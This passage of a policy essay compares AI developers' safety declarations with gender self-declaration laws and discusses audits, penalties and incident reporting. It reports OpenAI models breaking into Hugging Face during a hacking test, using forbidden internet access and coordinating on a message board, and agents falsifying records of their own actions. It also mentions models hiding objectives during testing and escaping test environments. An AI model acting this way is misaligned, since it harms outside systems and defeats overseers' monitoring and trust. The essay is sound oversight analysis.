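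Deciding which changes should require a new declaration is difficult. If every small update requires a full declaration, developers will spend their time on paperwork and readers will ignore the declarations. A developer can also divide a large update into small ones if only large updates count. One solution is to run a short, fixed set of tests after every update and require a new declaration when the results differ by a set amount from those at the last full declaration. Comparing against the last full declaration, rather than the last update, prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed.

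Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose machine-readable labels that carry version numbers and accompany a model, in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. Their labels cover bias, energy use and data sources, but a similar format could show whether a safety declaration applies to the version in use.

### Staff who contradict the report

Employees may know about a missing result that no outside test would reveal. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for a wide range of claims. Protecting whistleblowers costs little compared with an audit, though some complaints will be mistaken and some disclosures could expose dangerous information. A confidential channel to the appointed auditor would reduce that danger and fill the gap that California's whistleblower rules leave for outside evaluators.

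The protection should cover an employee who contradicts the report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. Outsiders who test models need similar protection, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for them.

Gender self-declaration has no real counterpart. An applicant has no staff, and Germany's ban on revealing a person's former gender entry protects their private life. A company can ask for protection of its trade secrets, but it has no comparable claim to conceal a danger to the public.

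### Check circumstances and leave inner states alone

The most useful idea to borrow from the gender laws is to limit what a check examines. The Justizministerkonferenz resolution would let officials consider only outward circumstances they can document. A German court had already tried a similar limit.

In *Missbrauch einer Erklärung zur Änderung des Geschlechtseintrags und des Vornamens* (2025), the Würzburg local court (AG Würzburg) held that registries have no general power to test whether a declaration is true but may act against obvious abuse. The applicant had removed their gender entry and changed their first names, after deregistering from Germany the day before the declaration. They had also demanded the deletion of all earlier records and told the registry that both parents would soon make declarations too, and that after a change of surname all three would have a completely new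 identity. The court concluded that the applicant wanted to conceal their identity and ordered the registry to restore the old entry.

The applicant's own words and actions were strong evidence of that purpose, and the court could weigh them without deciding anyone's gender identity. Its other reasons were weaker. It put the chance of three trans people in one family at close to zero, but calculated this as if the relatives were unrelated. It also held against the applicant that the new first names would have suited the old entry. As in the Las Palmas case, a check limited to documented facts had begun to rely on signs that truthful applicants may also show.

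An auditor can establish when an AI developer ran a test, which version it tested, what other results it had and whether anyone objected in writing, without deciding whether the executives sincerely believed the model was safe. Their sincerity hardly matters if the company left out an unwelcome result. The same approach works for a model that breaks a rule, because an auditor can check its logs to see what it did without deciding whether it meant to.

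However, the reasons for not examining a person's inner states mostly don't apply to a model. Examining a model's internal activity may even be necessary, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*).

In some research, detectors that read a model's internal activity caught at least 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, such detectors will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. They also need access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom get. For now, a flagged response is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor basis for penalising its developer.

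### An unaltered report can still be false

Some technical checks prove only that nobody has altered a report or swapped the model. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if the file changes. If the fingerprints of the tested and released models match, they are the same model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could go further by running a test both sides have approved, while keeping the developer's model and the tester's questions secret.

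This shows that the result hasn't been altered, but whether it is accurate depends on the test. If the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, the hardware will still certify the misleading score. Similarly, a registry can confirm who is making a declaration without checking what the person says about their identity.

Integrity checks are still useful because they rule out some ways of cheating, such as testing a weaker model than the one on sale. A reader who sees "verified" on a system card should ask whether someone confirmed that the claim was true or only that the file was genuine.

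### Rewards for owning up

A developer that discovers a false statement in an old system card can correct it or hope that nobody notices. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied how an authority can encourage people to report their own offences. Self-reporting saves the cost of detecting those who come forward and replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

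Suppose the fine for a misreport is $500 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A company that has misreported then expects to pay $100 million if it stays silent. If it can come forward and pay $90 million instead, it saves $10 million on average. The discount hardly weakens the deterrent, because a company considering a misreport still expects to pay at least $90 million. But with California's maximum fine of $1 million, silence would cost only $200,000 on average, and no discount on that would matter much to a large developer.

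The penalty discount for self-reporting should end when an investigation begins, or companies will wait to report until they see whether they get caught. A developer that promptly corrects an honest error should not be fined, because a fine would give it a reason not to look for errors. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a model of AI training and finds that penalties alone can favour hidden misconduct, whereas rewarding honest reports does not necessarily do so.

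### Rules for one claim

For example, the claim "this model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon" is too vague to check because of the word "meaningful", so the authority should first turn it into a comparison. One group of people with a stated level of training would use the model with its safeguards off, and a similar group would use ordinary search tools and older models. Both would attempt harmless stand-in tasks, and the claim would fail if the first group did better by more than a margin set in advance.

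| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who attests | The head of testing signs for the results; a senior officer signs that no contrary result is missing |
| Who checks | A government institute, or an accredited tester that the authority assigns and pays from a common fund |
| How they check | They rerun some of the developer's tests, use private tests of their own and confirm that they have the version due for release |
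| What they publish | A verdict, the level of assurance and any disagreement, but no hazardous details |
| What triggers a new declaration | Further training; new tools; weaker safeguards; a marked shift in the short tests; credible contrary evidence from staff or outsiders; six months without a new declaration |
| If the result is unclear | The developer treats the claim as false and keeps the model's restrictions |
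| Penalties | None for a promptly corrected error; a reduced fine for owning up to a misreport; a fine well above the likely gain for concealing one |

The comparison has to be large enough to support the claim. Suppose a fifth of the people without the model succeed, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If both groups do equally well with 30 people in each, the model could still be raising the success rate by up to 17 points, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take almost 90 people in each group. A small trial that finds no difference should therefore count as inconclusive.

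The checker should keep its tests secret from the developer, so that nobody can train the model to pass them, and from the public, because even the questions may be hazardous. Outsiders will therefore have to trust the checker to some extent, and a second institute should periodically review its work confidentially.

If the developer plans to let anyone download the model, the claim must also cover further training by others, and the check must be finished before release.

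## Studying outcomes after reports are accepted

Even good checks let some false reports through, so an authority also needs to study what happens after it accepts a report. It can do this only if someone has kept the right records from the start.

### What to record

| Record | At a registry | For an AI developer's safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Everyone who declared a change | Every claim, with the model version it covers |
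| Refusals | Applications that registrars turned down | Releases that the developer or a regulator stopped |
| Reversals | Returns to the old entry; corrections by a court | Claims that the developer withdrew or corrected |
| Harms | Harm to other people and to the declarer | Accidents, misuse and near misses |
| Comparison period | The same figures under the old law | The same figures for earlier models or safeguards |
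| Chance of noticing misuse | Who would have spotted a false declaration, and how | How much of the model's activity anyone monitors |

A count of reversals can mislead unless the study also records people's reasons. Someone who returns to their old entry because of a hostile family has not admitted to a false declaration.

The Spanish government (2026) said in March, in reply to a written question from three members of parliament from the right-wing party Vox, that people had changed their registered sex 5,148 times in 2025. It had no figure for refusals, because people can apply at any civil registry office and the registries' software doesn't count refusals.

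That number matters because Spain relies on its registrars to stop misuse. They judge whether there may be fraud of law at the applicant's compulsory appearances, but nobody counts how often they find it. If they refused five people in 2025, they either met little misuse or rarely looked for it. If they refused 500, or about 9% of their decisions, researchers would want to know how many of those applicants were truthful. A useful record would therefore include the registrar's reason and the result of any appeal.

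In the same answer, the government attributed part of a sustained rise in recorded sexual offences to victims' greater willingness to report them. A study that compared crime figures before and after a reform could therefore mistake more reporting for more crime.

### Germany's evaluation

Germany has commissioned a much fuller study of its Self-Determination Act, to run from 2026 to 2029. According to InterVal's *Forschungsgrundlagen zur Evaluation des Gesetzes über die Selbstbestimmung*, the research firm will examine whether the Act achieves its aims, how registries apply it, whether it has unwanted side effects and whether it needs changing. The researchers will use official statistics, court rulings and nationwide online surveys, and will interview applicants, professionals and other experts. The federal family ministry will receive an interim and a final report. InterVal's project description,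 last updated in August 2026, contains no interim results.

The study should show how the procedure works in practice and whether it has helped the people who use it. If InterVal asks registrars how often they doubted or refused a declaration, it could also produce the figure that Spain lacks. Comparing the results with the situation before the Act will be harder, because the work began more than a year after the Act came into force and the researchers have to rely on old records and people's memories.

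The study probably can't measure how many people misreported. Court rulings cover only disputed cases, and few people would admit to a false declaration in a survey. The list technique that Blandfort and Pawar tried on AI models might encourage honest answers, but it is too imprecise for rare behaviour. If answers typically vary by about one item, measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 77,000 people in each of two groups, but only 28,364 people had used the law by March 2026.

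### One known case

The two well-documented German cases are the Würzburg ruling and the dispute over Liebich's entry. When Walter and Neugebauer questioned Berlin's government in summer 2026, it knew only of the Liebich case, although the Würzburg court had ruled nine months earlier. Officials in one state can therefore miss even a published judgment from another. The two cases and Berlin's answer do not provide a national count.

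For example, one known false declaration among the 28,364 would imply a rate of 0.0035% if people notice every false declaration. If they notice only one in a hundred, there would be about a hundred false declarations in total, a rate of about 0.35%. The count of known cases can't show which assumption about detection is right.

Chance widens the range further. If one in a hundred false declarations is detected, 474 of them would produce no more than one known case about 5% of the time. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-declaration rate of up to 1.7%. Supporters of the law can reply that false declarations nobody notices have probably done little harm to others, though critics can answer that some victims never complain.

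Researchers can estimate the chance of detection by comparing two separate searches. Suppose registrars list 20 abusive declarations, and a search of court files finds ten, five of which are also on the registrars' list. The registrars caught half of the cases in the court files, so they probably caught about half of all cases, which suggests a total of about 40. This assumes that the two searches are independent, but cases often reach court because a registrar was suspicious, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Neither search would find a false declaration that left no outward sign.

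### What OpenAI knew in July 2026

AI developers also have trouble detecting events, even those on their own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report the following month. The table combines that report with *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report from deeplearning.ai.

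| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw a model using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found a serious break-in on an internal system and took the system offline |
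| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Shut out an intruder that had entered two days earlier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the break-in without knowing its source, and told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received a new internal alert but saw no link to Hugging Face |
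| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and found the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced that its own models were involved |

OpenAI recognised that the intruder was its own models four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and almost eight weeks after one of its teams saw warning signs. It accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the models' messages to one another. OpenAI might have found the link without Hugging Face's announcement, since its own alert on 19 July led it to the stolen credentials. By then, its models had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days.

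This makes it harder to separate errors from misreports. If OpenAI had declared on 14 July that its test environment had kept its models contained, the statement would have been false. The executive who signed it might have believed it, even though a team at the company had already seen evidence against it. A law that punishes misreports has to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Other incidents came to light only later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In September, Mission Local recounted a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. That incident had not been disclosed before, so a count of public incidents in June would have missed it.

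### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study what the models had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, had used the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

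The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how OpenAI had investigated it. The timeline of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore rests on the company's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and were not asked to confirm.

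Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, and it shared about 1,300 detailed records of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

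Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about not being invited again.

An outcome study would need data on how often such behaviour occurs, which this investigation did not cover. METR now wants investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has already searched millions of its own past runs with better methods for spotting such behaviour. Comparing the results with its original alerts could show how much its monitoring missed, although outsiders would have to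 trust the company's search.

### What developers have to report

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents California's AI law as a way to generate evidence about risks for later policy. The law requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, developers need to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

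Few events qualify for mandatory reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

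A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. In July, Arnold and Llerena had found it unclear whether the incident qualified, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Two weeks after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records examined. This finding strengthens the case for calling the incident deception, although it would still be hard to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased. The incident supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that companies must classify an incident before anyone has gathered the information needed to do so.

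The duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models less will have less to report. Developers that volunteer information may also face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A ranking by reported incidents could therefore put the most careful developer last. To interpret the numbers, researchers would need to know how many runs each developer monitored and how closely.

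After a release, a developer can examine what its model does on the developer's own servers, within the limits of users' privacy. It can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it has to wait for a victim, customer or researcher to tell it.

Outside researchers will learn little from California's reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services need only produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines them. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but researchers who don't know which model a report is about can't compare the outcome with what the model's system card declared.

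### Twenty releases without a disaster

Suppose developers release 20 models after declaring each one safe, and no disaster follows. If every release carried the same probability *r* of a disaster, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − *r*)²⁰.

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only risks above about 14% per release. The risk may be much lower, but any argument that it is has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of the models. Reducing the limit to 1% would take 299 releases without a disaster.

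Even these figures are too optimistic if the releases resemble one another, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. If the 20 releases were variants of only five models, and variants of the same model always failed together, the limit would rise from 14% to 45%.

### Why registries are easier to study

Germany's 28,364 declarations came from people who mostly decided separately, so one false declaration is weak evidence about the next person's. If no misuse were known, the calculation above would put the rate of noticed misuse at no more than about 0.01%. AI self-reports are less independent, because there are only a few leading developers and copies of a model share its faults. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were also assigning one another work, so counting them as 700 separate cases would make a single failure look like a precisely measured rate.

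A registry can also learn from its mistakes after accepting declarations, because a court can restore an entry and a prison can move an inmate. Critics concerned about assaults in women's prisons point out that some harm is permanent, but a single false declaration can affect only a limited number of people. A mistake about an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill many people before any study had results. For such dangers, an authority has to rely on checks before it accepts the report.

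A three-year study of the German law should still be relevant when it ends, because the people who use the law in 2029 will probably resemble those who used it in 2026. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months, so a three-year study of that model would have been out of date long before it ended.

Results from one setting may not apply in another, even when the model stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A low rate of trouble in customer use is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves in the laboratory, where it may run with fewer safeguards.

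AI researchers can put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, as AISI did after its own incident, whereas people who study registries can't rerun a person's decision to change their gender entry. Models don't last long enough to be observed for years, but such experiments can partly make up for that, as long as the model doesn't recognise the simulation and change its behaviour.

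### Frequent, minor failures

Outcome studies work well for AI failures that are common and do little damage, such as refusing a harmless request, inventing a source or ignoring a user's instruction. Suppose a model works around a permission check in one of every 10,000 tasks, and its developer monitors a million tasks a week. The developer will see about 100 cases a week, usually between about 80 and 120. If the count falls to 50 after an update, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

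The developer can also give the update to a randomly chosen half of its users and leave the other half with the old version. Both groups use the model in the same week, so a change in the kind of work people bring to it can't explain a difference between the groups. A legislature could hardly assign citizens randomly to two versions of a gender law.

Developers can also estimate how many cases their monitoring misses. Suppose the monitor flags 100 real cases in a million tasks, and reviewers then read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and find one more. That suggests the monitor missed about 100 cases and caught roughly half. One case is as weak a basis for an estimate here as it was in Germany, and the monitor could have missed more than 400. But the developer can improve the estimate by reading more tasks, whereas a registry would have to question more applicants about their identity.

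The reviewers should repeat this after every attempt to fix a fault. Hochberg warns that misconduct can be hidden, so fewer flagged cases don't always mean that fewer cases occurred.

Minor failures are sometimes early signs of serious ones. The events at OpenAI in May and June apparently did little damage, but investigating them more closely might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena therefore want developers to report unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards before anyone suffers harm. They suggest longer deadlines for most of these reports, to keep the burden reasonable.

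California is moving in this direction. In November 2026, the governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and use (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It doesn't give the number of tests developers ran, so readers can't tell how common such escapes are or whether they are becoming more frequent.
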